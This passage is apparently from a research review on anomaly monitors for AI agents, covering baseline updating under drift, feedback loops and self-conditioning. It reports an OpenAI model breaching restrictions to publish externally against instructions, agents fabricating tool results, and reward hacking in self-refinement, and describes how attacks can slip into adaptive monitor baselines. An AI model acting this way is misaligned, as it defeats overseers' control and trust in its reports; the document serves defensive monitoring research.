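The same problem could arise with the invoice agent if its company started paying foreign suppliers. A gated monitor might flag every session that uses the currency converter and learn only from domestic payments. After a year, it would model domestic payments very precisely but still flag every foreign one.

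The researchers read the command histories and confirmed that User 2 had narrower habits that changed little. Few of this user's commands fell outside the profile, so the gate had few to exclude wrongly. Updating corrected the initial limits, which had been slightly off. With the falling-similarity rule, false alarms dropped from 17.1% to 3.5%.

But some of user 2's commands were also common among the other users. When an intruder's commands resembled these, they passed the gate and joined the profile, which made it easier for later ones to pass. Detection of user 4 fell from 96.1% to 26.2%.

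Across all users, the falling-similarity rule matched or beat the frozen profile in 52% of acceptance tests but did worse in nearly 85% of detection tests. The rule for uncertain cases beat the frozen profile in 60% of acceptance tests and did worse in 90% of detection tests. On these data, choosing sequences automatically led to few extra acceptances and many extra misses.

The simulated intruders were ordinary users doing their own work, who did not try to imitate the account's owner and arrived all at once. Someone who imitated the owner would presumably be harder to catch. Because of the averaging, the monitor also needs about 90 tokens before it can respond to an intruder. Lane and Brodley accepted this delay because they were looking for people who exploit an account over a long period, but an invoice agent could make many payments in 90 steps.

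### Asking people about a few samples

Lane and Brodley's monitor could not determine whether something it had flagged was legitimate. The traces alone may not contain the answer, so a person or some other outside source has to supply it. But people can label only a small part of the data. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection), a system that tries to pick the samples whose labels will help most.

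OWAD first converts the detector's score for each sample into the share of known normal samples that look less normal than that sample. This share is similar to a conformal p-value, so if nothing has changed, the shares for new data should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

It then sorts the converted scores into bins and compares the old and new histograms. If a bin contains a share Q of the old scores and a share P of the new ones, the difference between the histograms is

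D = Σ P × log(P / Q),

where the sum runs over all the bins. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the histograms are identical. Suppose there are ten bins, each with 10% of the old scores. If 40% of the new scores fall in the lowest bin and the rest are spread evenly, D is about 0.31. To find out whether chance could explain such a difference, OWAD mixes the old and new scores together, splits them at random many times and calculates D for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a D this large, it concludes that normal behaviour has shifted.

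OWAD next selects a set of old and new samples that together reproduce the new histogram. It uses as many old samples and as few new ones as it can, because someone has already checked the old ones. In the example, old samples can reproduce most of the new histogram, but too few of them have very low scores, so most of the samples sent to a reviewer would come from the lowest bin. OWAD also sends the reviewer any new sample whose score lies outside the range of the old scores. The reviewer removes real anomalies, and the rest become training data. Old samples that no longer help to reproduce the new histogram represent behaviour that has died out.

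Finally, OWAD retrains the detector, a neural network, without letting it forget old behaviour that is still normal. It minimises

L + λ Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ′ − θᵢ)²,

where L is the detector's usual training error, θᵢ and θᵢ′ are the values of parameter *i* before and after the update, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weight Ωᵢ is large if the parameter matters for old samples that still represent normal behaviour. Retraining can therefore change a parameter freely if it mattered only for behaviour that has died out.

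Han and colleagues tested OWAD on ten years of network traffic, 214 days of logs from a supercomputer, and 58 days of login records from a large laboratory. On the supercomputer logs, they updated the detector once, with labels for at most 30% of the new data, then tested it on data from the same period and from two later ones. The table shows the results for the period of the update and for the second one after it:

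| | False alarms, same period | Misses, same period | False alarms, two periods later | Misses, two periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 | 6,585 | 39 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 | 6,213 | 28 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 | 2,519 | 35 |

OWAD cut false alarms by 38% at first and by 62% two periods later, with slightly fewer misses each time. Ordinary retraining with the same number of labels barely reduced false alarms. For that retraining, the researchers had labelled samples close to the detection threshold, which are little help in learning how the rest of normal behaviour has changed.

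Han and colleagues judged it enough to label 10% of the new network traffic, which came to 5,000 connections once a year, and 5% of the new login records. The supercomputer logs needed 30%, but so many lines were identical that people had to label fewer than 1,000 for the first update. With few labels, some rival methods did worse than no update. Some did better than OWAD when people labelled nearly everything, so OWAD is mainly useful when reviewers are scarce.

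Updating early worked better than waiting for more change. The detector's F1 score in the third period was about 0.65 when the researchers updated the detector in the first period, but below 0.45 when they waited until the second, even though the training data were more recent. They suspect that a large shift is harder to recover from than a small one.

They also tried OWAD for 18 weeks on equipment that controls part of China's power grid. On one device, more people had started to use a file-transfer service. On another, a system update had changed the order in which programs started. Updating the model in week 9 reduced the false alarms in week 18 from 1,678 to 154 on the first device and from 3,103 to 98 on the second. An operator took half an hour to label and explain about 200 log entries for one device. If reviewing the invoice agent took that long each time the company changed its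 suppliers or software, it would add little work.

However, nobody knew what real anomalies the power-grid data contained, so this trial couldn't measure how many the detector missed. The researchers also left the problems of mistaken labels and deliberate attacks on OWAD for later work. If a reviewer labels a forged invoice as normal, OWAD will train the detector to accept it.

### On a schedule or after a detected change?

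OWAD checks for a shift before it asks for labels. An operator could instead retrain the monitor on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has changed. Poenaru-Olaru, Karpova and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Anomaly Detector Ready for Change?*, compared these two policies on 67 records of web traffic at Yahoo and 17 records of server activity, such as processor use. They trained each detector on the first half of a record and tested it on the second. Under the scheduled policy, they retrained weekly for the web traffic and daily for the servers.

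Triggered retraining relied on a drift detector called FEDD. It summarises a stretch of data by features such as its variance and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones, and signals a change when these differ enough from those of a reference stretch. The researchers also compared retraining on the full history with retraining on a sliding window, which drops the oldest data. With an autoencoder designed for sequences, the F1 scores were:

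| Update policy | Web traffic | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Full history, on schedule | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Full history, after detected drift | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Sliding window, on schedule | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Sliding window, after detected drift | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Any form of retraining was better than none, and retraining on a schedule did at least as well as waiting for the drift detector, FEDD, to signal a change. With the sliding window, the two policies had nearly the same precision, so the schedule's advantage came from catching more anomalies. On web traffic, recall was 0.59 with a schedule and 0.55 with triggered retraining. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest that FEDD missed some changes. Triggered retraining may still make sense if each update takes hours of review, because it avoids updates for records that haven't changed.

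By contrast, a second detector scored lower on web traffic with a sliding window (0.19) than without updates (0.25). This detector analyses the frequencies in a record. It probably needs a long record to estimate them, and the window shortens the record. A third detector, which also uses frequencies, scored 0.82 on server data when it processed the whole second half of a record at once, but only 0.05 when it processed one day at a time. An operator who plans daily updates should therefore test the detector on daily batches first.

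The sliding window improved both precision and recall here, whereas Lane and Brodley's window caused very many false alarms. One likely reason is that Lane and Brodley's window contained only behaviour that the monitor had already accepted. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues instead removed labelled anomalies from the autoencoder's training data, so legitimate behaviour could enter that data even if the detector had flagged it. An operator has such labels only if someone reviews the data, so a monitor that retrains without review may perform worse.

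### How much to replace

A monitor can replace only part of its model at each update. *Telosian*, by Olarra Maldonado, Meeuwissen and colleagues, describes a system that replaces more of the model when it measures more drift. Its detector is an *isolation forest*, a collection of decision trees that split the data at random. An anomaly differs from most other points, so a few splits usually separate it from the rest. If the forest has T trees and the measured drift is ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, the system rounds νT down to a power of two and replaces that many of the oldest trees. In a forest of 512 trees, it replaces 32 when drift is 0.1 and 256 when drift is 0.7.

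Olarra Maldonado and colleagues compared Telosian with a method that replaces the same number of trees every time. The data came from the servers of an internet company. The researchers joined the records of different machines end to end, which created sudden changes:

| Group of servers | False alarms, fixed number | False alarms, Telosian | Misses, fixed number | Misses, Telosian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
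| 1 | 15,616 | 9,403 | 5,084 | 6,171 |
| 2 | 12,993 | 9,670 | 3,610 | 3,846 |
| 3 | 7,282 | 7,159 | 5,262 | 5,259 |

Telosian raised 40% fewer false alarms on the first group, but its misses rose by 21% because it trains the new trees on all the recent data, including anomalies. When many similar anomalies arrive close together, Telosian flags the early ones and then treats the rest as normal. The researchers argue that this may be acceptable, because the early flags give experts time to investigate and later ones would be repetitive. That is reasonable for a broken server, but with forged invoices, each later miss is another payment to the thief unless someone acts on the first flag.

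*From Noise to Signal* (2026), a study of security logs, describes the same loss of sensitivity in the statistical baselines of common monitoring tools. It notes that malicious activity can become statistically normal and still be implausible for a human user, for instance because it is too regular or never stops. Checking for these signs wouldn't carry over directly to an AI agent, which may have good reason to work at regular intervals all night. The invoice agent's operator could instead use a fixed rule about the work itself, such as requiring an approved order for every payment.

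Replacing old trees also discards behaviour that may return. *Adaptive Model Pooling for Online Deep Anomaly Detection* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes ARCUS, a method for data streams that keeps a pool of autoencoders instead. For each new batch, ARCUS compares each model's average anomaly score with its average on the batch it was last trained on. It treats a small difference as a sign that the model still fits. If at least one model fits well, ARCUS updates the best one. Otherwise, it trains a new model on the batch and merges it with any existing models that are similar enough. For the invoice agent, such a pool could keep a model of month-end work from one month to the next.

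On ten datasets, including images, insect sensors and gas sensors, ARCUS improved the AUROC of three kinds of autoencoder by an average of 6.3% to 10.7% over versions that kept updating a single model. Merging only similar models was up to 17% more accurate than merging everything into one model, and up to 13% more accurate than never merging. But the type of autoencoder could matter more than the update rule. On the gas-sensor data, ARCUS had an AUROC of 0.878 with one type and 0.573 with another, while the second type did better on the insect-sensor data.

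ARCUS does not filter out suspicious data before an update either. Anomalies made up only 1% of each dataset, so they had little influence on a batch. If an attack filled most of a batch, ARCUS might create a new model that treats the attack as normal.

### Update rules for AI agents

The TraceAegis and TrajAD studies did not test updating. Neither did Abbasi and colleagues, but when they gave detectors unfamiliar tools, they found that hiding some tool names during training prevented most of the extra false alarms without any later update. Before choosing an update rule, an operator could therefore check whether the original training can prepare the detector for expected changes, such as new tools.

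*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes an update rule for AI agents. Its monitor compares the text of each prompt with stored examples of good and bad task patterns, which serve as its model of normal, and raises an alert if the prompt is too far from the good ones or too close to a bad one. Users mark each alert as a true or false positive, and a retraining command uses these labels to propose a new set of examples. Before the new set takes effect, the software runs the same evaluation on both sets to prevent an update from making the monitor worse without anyone noticing.

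This arrangement combines human labels with a check before each update, but the evidence for it is limited. The evaluation uses 100 synthetic prompts, half good and half bad. A set that does well on those prompts may still be wrong if the agent's work changes. Users also label only alerts, so a harmful prompt that causes no alert never produces a correction. The developers estimate from a theoretical analysis that asking about borderline alerts first would reduce the labelling work by a factor of ten, but they leave a study with real users for later.

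A language model could also take over some of the labelling. *CALM* (2025) uses one as a judge while adapting a detector for measurements taken over time. It suggests retraining the detector when the judge keeps an unusually large share of the data, since that is a sign of drift. It also warns that frequent adaptation takes time and money, and that the results depend partly on how reliable the judge is. That reliability is in some doubt for agent traces, because Pinjari (2026), who used a language model to screen the synthetic traces in *AgentDrift*, found that harmless traces designed to look suspicious could fool it. An update rule that relied on such a judge might keep rejecting unusual but legitimate work, which would narrow the model of normal just as Lane and Brodley's gate did.

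Suitable test data are also scarce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report a lack of datasets that contrast normal agent traces with anomalous ones, and even the newer datasets aren't designed for testing updates. AgentDrift labels each of its 71,024 steps as benign, the point where a malicious instruction enters, a hijacked step, or an instruction that failed. It uses "drift" to mean a change within one session, after an agent reads such an instruction. A single language model generated all the traces, so the data contain no model upgrade for a baseline to adapt to. Olarra Maldonado and colleagues measured so little drift in existing security datasets that they had to create more by joining records together.

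A proper test would need several months of an agent's traces in their original order, with the dates of legitimate changes such as a new supplier or a new model. It would also need attacks, some starting on the same day as a legitimate change and some growing slowly. Researchers could then run four baselines on the same traces: one that is frozen, one that is gated, one that absorbs everything and one that waits for human review. They should report false alarms and misses before and after each change, and the hours of review each rule required.

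Even that test would miss how the monitor's decisions affect the agent's later behaviour, because the data is recorded beforehand. Lane and Brodley's users would have typed the same commands whatever the monitor did. But an invoice agent may save a mistaken note on Monday and read it on Tuesday. If the monitor had stopped it on Monday, Tuesday's trace would have been different.

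## How do an agent's outputs come back as its inputs?

A *feedback loop* is a path by which an agent's outputs change its later inputs or those of other agents. For example, an invoice agent might save a mistaken note on Monday and read it on Tuesday. Outputs can return within a session through the transcript, later through files and other stored data, or through other agents and people who respond to them.

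### The session's own transcript

At each step, the agent's model reads the history of the session so far. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who study how agents cope with changes in their tools, write the history at step *t* as

hₜ = (q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where q is the user's request, each a is an action the agent took and each o is what it observed afterwards. At step 50, the model's input therefore includes 49 of its own actions. The 49 observations also depend partly on the agent, because it chose what to search for and which files to open.

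*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) quotes an analyst's notes on a failed run in ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The agent wrote itself summaries as it worked. One summary left out which objects it had visited and what it had found there, and all the later summaries left out the same details. In another failed run, an agent on a simulated shopping site kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

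Such repetition can mislead a monitor that predicts each step of a session from the earlier ones. The tenth identical mistake is easier to predict than the first, so the anomaly score may fall as the session gets worse.

### Files, memory and other stored data

The transcript usually ends with the session, but anything the agent saved remains. Suppose the invoice agent misreads a supplier's payment terms as 3 days instead of 30 and saves the error in the supplier's file. In every later session that uses the file, the agent will pay that supplier 27 days early. If the supplier sends one invoice a year, the mistake may not show up for twelve months.

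Tickets and web pages can have the same effect. A support agent that closes a ticket with a wrong explanation may find that ticket when it searches for similar cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) warns that stored memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next, citing the example of an agent that recalls one person's health data in a new session. The second session can therefore go wrong even though its user did nothing unusual.

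In the invoice agent's trace, the later session contains a call to open the supplier's file and the result, 3 days. The trace would look the same if someone in the finance department had typed the 3. Unless it also records who last changed the file, the monitor can't detect that the agent is reading its own mistake.

### Other agents and people

An agent's output can reach the public internet even when the agent has been told to keep it internal, as happened in a case OpenAI described in July 2026. OpenAI had given one of its models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. Under the benchmark's own instructions, however, participants submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead.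 It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to keep it off the internet, then published its submission, which contained a new method called PowerCool for gradually reducing the size of the adjustments made during training.

OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six successive record-breaking entries cite it, and they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which a third company was evaluating on the same benchmark. Claude had read the submission and built on it.

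An output that OpenAI had not authorised thus became ordinary input for another company's model. Closing the submission did not remove the method from later entries. If OpenAI gave its model the benchmark again and let it study the current record, the model would find its own method in other people's code. In this case, the citations make the path easy to trace. The method was also good, and a bad one would probably have spread less because a speedrun entry has to achieve a measured result, whereas a false claim about a supplier does not have to pass such a test.

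Agents can also write to each other directly. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described agents exchanging messages on a shared board. Syed and colleagues say one risk for agents that work together as equals is that they converge on an incorrect view. A monitor that compares each agent with its peers would not flag a mistake they all shared.

People respond to agents too. If the invoice agent pays invoices marked "urgent" first, suppliers will notice, and more of them will start marking their invoices urgent. The monitor will record a lasting change in the inputs that looks like a change in the suppliers' business, although the agent caused it.

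### Why the inputs stop being independent

Statisticians call observations *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) if they all come from the same source and none of them affects the others. A feedback loop can violate both conditions. Tuesday's session depends on Monday's if the agent reads a note it wrote on Monday, and the source changes as the agent adds to its files.

The false-alarm guarantee for conformal p-values needs only exchangeability, a weaker condition, but a loop can break that too. If a mistaken note gives every session that reads it a high score, high scores will come in runs. Someone given the sessions in shuffled order could then often tell which ones belonged next to each other.

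As a result, a set of reference sessions may contain much less information than its size suggests. Suppose the correlation between the scores of neighbouring sessions is ρ, between sessions two apart ρ², and so on. For estimating the average score, n such sessions are worth only about

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 1,000 sessions are worth about 333. With ρ = 0.9, they are worth about 53. The operator may believe that the baseline covers a wide range of work when it mostly records the consequences of a few old notes.

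A conformal test martingale could detect the loop, but its alarm would not show whether the outside world had changed or the agent had changed its own inputs. WATCH also needs the data to settle into one new distribution after a shift, which may never happen if the agent keeps rewriting its files.

### How errors compound

Researchers encountered this problem in *imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert from records of what the expert saw and did. Once the program acts by itself, its actions determine what it sees next. For example, a program that learned to steer from a good driver will have been trained on few views from the edge of the road. If a small error takes it there, the view is unfamiliar and the program is more likely to make another error.

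Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the program chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the expected total cost over T steps satisfies

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

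The square arises because the program has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be at most Tε.

This limit describes the worst case, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems do show growth of this kind. In one example, due to Matti Kääriäinen, a program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own previous prediction. The expected number of mistakes is then

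T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε + 1/2.

With an error rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Steps | Expected mistakes if errors don't spread | Expected mistakes in the example | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

When a task grows from 10 steps to 100, the program makes almost ninety times as many mistakes. An operator who tested the program only on short tasks would badly underestimate its error rate on long ones.

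Errors spread much less if they are easy to recover from. Ross and colleagues show that if one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to T. The error rate ε is measured in the situations that the program itself brings about, not the expert's. If the invoice agent misreads an order number, the look-up fails and it reads the invoice again, so u is about one step. If it saves the wrong payment terms, no error message appears and every later payment to that supplier is affected.

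The theory applies to language models only by analogy. They first learn by predicting text that people wrote, which resembles copying an expert. But developers now train many of them further on tasks the models carry out themselves, so they have some practice dealing with their own mistakes.

### When the world responds to a prediction

A program that makes no mistakes can still change its inputs. *Performative prediction*, a theory that researchers introduced in 2020, deals with predictions that affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. Suppose the invoice agent predicts the price of a box of paper and includes the prediction in each purchase order. Suppliers see it and adjust their prices. If the agent predicts θ dollars, they charge an average of

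60 + 0.5θ.

When the agent predicts $100, the suppliers charge $110. The agent updates its prediction to $110, and they charge $115. Further updates take the price to $117.50 and eventually to $120, where the suppliers charge what the agent predicts and updating no longer changes the prediction. In the theory, this point is called *performatively stable* because the prediction matches the outcomes that follow from acting on it.

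The central results give conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable point. Retraining does so in this example because raising the prediction by a dollar raises the price by only 50 cents. If it raised the price by $1.10, each update would move the price further than the last. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, cites work on several learners that influence the same data, where behaviour can range from stable to chaotic.

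A monitor that uses prediction error as its anomaly score would flag nothing at the stable point, where the error is zero. But the company is paying $20 more per box than the agent first predicted, and it would pay $100 again if the agent predicted $80.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any change in the distribution of an algorithm's data that is caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. A crash-prediction program trained in summer will receive unfamiliar data when it snows, but that shift isn't auto-induced, because the program didn't cause the snow. If the program warns drivers and they brake, crashes become rarer. This shift is auto-induced, and it is what the designers wanted. A monitor that treated every effect of an agent on its surroundings as a fault would therefore often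 be wrong.

Krueger and colleagues were more worried about systems that benefit from the shift in ways nobody intended. A news recommender built to predict clicks accurately can improve by learning its users' interests, but also by driving away users who are hard to predict or making people's interests more predictable. WATCH might classify the loss of users as a covariate shift and the change in interests as a concept shift, but neither diagnosis would show that the recommender caused the shift.

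In an experiment to find out when a learner exploits such a loop, the learner had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero. The penalty was the squared error, so the best prediction for each number considered alone was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number, the first would be exactly zero in the next round. Doing this added at least 0.25 to the expected penalty in the current round but removed the first number's variance from the expected penalty in the next round.

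Ordinary training, which reduces only the current error, led the learner to predict zero as intended. The researchers then trained several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With this method, many learners could end up making the false prediction. Copying favours learners with low errors at the end of a period, so it favoured those that had made the next round easier. In a simulated news recommender, the same training method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

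The researchers built the possibility of drift into this simulation, so it can't show how often real recommenders cause drift, and they did not test AI agents. But the experiment suggests that changing the training method can alter how strongly a system affects its own inputs, even if its stated goal stays the same. After a model upgrade, an operator can't assume that the feedback loop has the same strength as before.

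### Experiments on language models

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier ones. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time.

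The models became less accurate as the turns went on. A model that got 99% of turns right throughout would have an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. For Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, the chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure fell too, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

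One possible reason is that models perform worse when they have more text to read. Another is *self-conditioning*, in which errors in the transcript make further errors more likely. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues kept the transcript the same length but replaced the model's earlier answers with answers they had written, varying how many were wrong.

Both explanations were partly right. In the smaller models, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained errors.

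However, the Qwen3 models trained to write out their reasoning before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many of the earlier answers were wrong, even if all of them were. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Many agents now use models of this kind, so self-conditioning may be less of a problem than the main experiment suggests. But the invoice agent often has to rely on its earlier work, such as when it needs to know which invoices it has already paid.

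To look for the effect in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read notes that other researchers had made on failed agent runs. They estimated that the following shares of failures resembled self-conditioning:

| Benchmark | Task | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | General assistance | about 20% |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 33% |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 48% |

They acknowledge that deciding which steps in these tasks are correct takes judgement. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't produce a better step, in which case removing the mistake from its transcript wouldn't help. Only the experiment with altered histories can rule out this explanation.

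*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model edits an essay, a language-model judge scores the new version and comments on it, and the cycle repeats. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores were similar to people's for the original essays but much higher for the edited versions. The researchers also had a judge comment on the essays outside the cycle, and concluded that the repeated refinement was critical to this gap.

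The gap was more likely to appear when the writer and the judge read the same conversation history, and a longer shared history made it larger. The effect was weaker with GPT-4. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current systems. The role of shared history is still relevant to monitoring, because an LLM judge that reads everything the agent has written about its own work might also become too generous.

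Lv and colleagues studied disturbances that start outside the agent. They describe *cascading* shifts, in which a changed tool result enters the agent's history and affects every later decision. An agent that misreads a tool result may base the rest of its task on that error, whereas an image classifier can mislabel one picture without affecting how it labels the next.

They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 6,050 examples of looking up places and doing calculations, then changed the environment and tested it on 880 others. In one test, a familiar tool had a new description that forbade its use. In another, the tool replied that it was out of date and named a replacement. A third reversed the order in which the agent had to call the tools. In the last, a necessary tool failed and the agent should have declined the task. The table compares the model before training with a version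 that had learned from successful examples:

| | Before training | After training on successful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy, forbidden tool | −29.8 points | −50.4 points |
| Change in accuracy, replacement tool | −8.5 points | −45.3 points |
| Change in accuracy, reversed order | −8.5 points | −28.0 points |
| Correctly declined the impossible task | 12.2% | 0.2% |

The trained model lost more accuracy in every test, although training had improved it on the original tasks. Lv and colleagues argue that this happened because it was trained only on histories in which every tool call succeeded. When a tool replied with the name of its replacement, the model often treated the reply as a success, invented a result and carried on. The invented result then became part of the history for the remaining steps. When the researchers added examples of unexpected tool replies to the training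 data, the loss in the replacement test shrank to 3.2 points.

A second version of the model, trained by trial and error, usually recognised that a tool it needed had failed, but it still tended to make up an answer. If the invoice agent did this after its bank connection failed, it might record a payment that it never made, and it would then treat that record as fact in its next session.

The accuracy figures are for complete tasks, so they show that a changed environment makes agents fail more often, but not how much of the loss comes from the first wrong step and how much from the later errors it causes. Separating the two would require an experiment like Sinha and colleagues', which alters one step of the history and leaves the rest alone.

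### An adaptive baseline in a loop

A small calculation can show what such a loop does to a monitor. It is an illustration, not a model of any real agent. Suppose the invoice agent keeps a reference price for a box of paper in a file. Each week it reads the price x and produces a new estimate, which is too high by b because the agent wrongly includes a delivery charge. The next price in the file is a mixture. A share g comes from the agent's estimate, and the rest comes from an outside price list, which always gives u:

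x(t+1) = (1 − g)u + g(x(t) + b).

The price stops changing when x(t+1) = x(t), which happens at

x = u + gb/(1 − g).

If half the input comes from the agent, the price settles at b above the outside price, and if 90% does, it settles at 9b above. If all of it does (g = 1), the price rises by b every week without limit. The agent makes the same small error each time, so the error's effect depends almost entirely on how much of its own output the agent reads.

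Now suppose that the outside price is $100 and the error is $2. The monitor keeps a moving average of the price that the agent reads, gives each new week a weight of 0.1, and raises an alarm if the price differs from this average by more than $10. Both start at $100:

| Week | Price if g = 0.5 | Price if g = 0.9 | Adaptive baseline if g = 0.9 | Gap if g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101.00 | $101.80 | $100.00 | $1.80 |
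| 5 | $101.94 | $107.37 | $101.47 | $5.90 |
| 10 | $102.00 | $111.72 | $104.75 | $6.97 |
| 20 | $102.00 | $115.81 | $110.95 | $4.86 |
| 50 | $102.00 | $117.91 | $117.39 | $0.52 |

With g = 0.9, the price rises by almost $18, but the gap never exceeds $7. As with the slow rise in tool calls, the monitor raises no alarm, with or without a gate. Its baseline ends up above $117, so the monitor would flag the correct price if someone restored it.

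In reality g would vary from week to week, and the operator might not have even a rough estimate of it. None of the experiments above measured g for a working agent. The agent's error might also change as the price rises, or a person might notice that paper has become expensive.

A baseline frozen at $100 would raise an alarm in week 8, when the price reaches $110.25. But the reviewer would still have to find out whether paper had become more expensive or the agent had been reading its own estimates. The agent's estimates are already mixed into the file, so the reviewer would need to check the outside price list. It still gives $100, which shows that paper hasn't become more expensive.

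## How can a monitor allow for the agent's own influence?

The outside price list helps the reviewer because the invoice agent can't change it. Often no such list exists, but the monitor can use its record of the agent's outputs to predict inputs. Suppose the agent emails 40 suppliers on Monday to ask for missing invoices, and 35 extra invoices arrive on Tuesday. A monitor that counts only inputs will record a sudden jump, but one that also reads Monday's emails will predict most of the extra invoices and can score just the difference between its prediction and what arrived.

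The prediction has to be accurate, though. In the paper-price calculation where 90% of the input comes from the agent, the price in the file settles at $118 and the agent's estimate at $120. A monitor that uses the correct 90% share calculates the outside price as (118 − 0.9 × 120) / 0.1 = $100. If it uses 80% instead, it gets (118 − 0.8 × 120) / 0.2 = $110, which wrongly suggests that paper has become more expensive.

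### Reading a web application's pages

*Protecting a Moving Target* (Maggi, Robertson and colleagues, 2009) develops this idea in detail for detectors that protect web applications, such as online shops and forums, from attack. These detectors learn what requests users normally send, including the order in which they visit pages and the values they enter. When developers change the site, legitimate requests look unfamiliar and set off false alarms.

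To find out how often sites change, the researchers visited one page on each of 2,264 public websites every hour from 29 January to 13 April 2009. In those eleven weeks, the number of forms changed on 922 sites (40.72%), and the number of input fields changed on 660 (29.15%). These counts would not include a form that replaced another, and some of the changes they do include may have had little effect on users' requests.

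The researchers' remedy relies on the fact that a web page largely determines what its reader can do next. In their example, a bank's account page links to two account histories, a transfer page and a logout page, and has forms for searching and sending feedback. The next request should use one of these links or forms. A request that goes straight to the final step of a transfer is suspicious because nothing on the page leads there. The feedback form also has a menu of three subjects, which gives the detector a complete list of legitimate values for that field.

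The detector therefore reads each page as the application sends it out. If a forum's developers add a time-zone field to a form, the detector finds the field before any user has filled it in, and creates a model for it without changing the rest of its baseline. The page supplies the permitted values if the field is a menu, but if users can type anything, the detector has to learn what is normal from later requests.

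Maggi and colleagues tested this on recorded traffic from 823 web applications, to which they added 1,000 attacks. They also inserted artificial changes, which would all have caused false alarms without the new method:

| Type of change | Anomalies caused | False alarms with the new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sequences of pages | 6,749 | 0 | 100% |
| New fields | 6,750 | 0 | 100% |
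| Changed values in existing fields | 5,785 | 4,821 | 16.6% |
| Total | 19,284 | 4,821 | 75% |

At the setting that produced these figures, the detector caught 97.3% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.144%. A site with a million harmless requests a day would still get about 1,440 false alarms.

The two perfect scores are partly due to the test's design. Whenever the researchers inserted a new page or field, they also edited the application's responses to include it, so the detector always had the information it needed. Some real applications create links with scripts that run in the user's browser, which this detector doesn't interpret. In *Concept-drift in web-based IDS*, Zanetti (2015) surveyed ways of handling changes to web applications and tested an existing method in simulated and real settings. The method meaningfully reduced only one type of alert, and Zanetti judged the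 approach not yet mature enough to reduce false alarms consistently.

### Can a monitor trust the agent's output?

Maggi and colleagues' method uses the application's pages to determine what users may do, so it assumes that nobody has compromised the application. If an attacker changed the pages, the detector would learn to treat malicious behaviour as normal. The researchers consider the assumption reasonable because an outside attacker would first have to break in by sending requests, which the detector should flag.

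An AI agent is a much less reliable authority. An attacker may be able to influence it with just an email, without exploiting a software flaw. Suppose a forged invoice leads the invoice agent to ask the thief for "updated bank details". The thief's reply follows from the agent's message, so a monitor that copied the web method would accept the reply and add it to its model of normal. The agent's mistakes can have the same effect without an attacker. If the agent wrongly asks 40 suppliers to resend their invoices, the duplicates will match the monitor's prediction.

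An agent's output can explain why an input arrived, but that doesn't make the input acceptable or justify adding it to the model of normal. The explanation is still useful to a reviewer, who can also spot inputs that the output doesn't explain, such as a reply from a supplier the agent never contacted.

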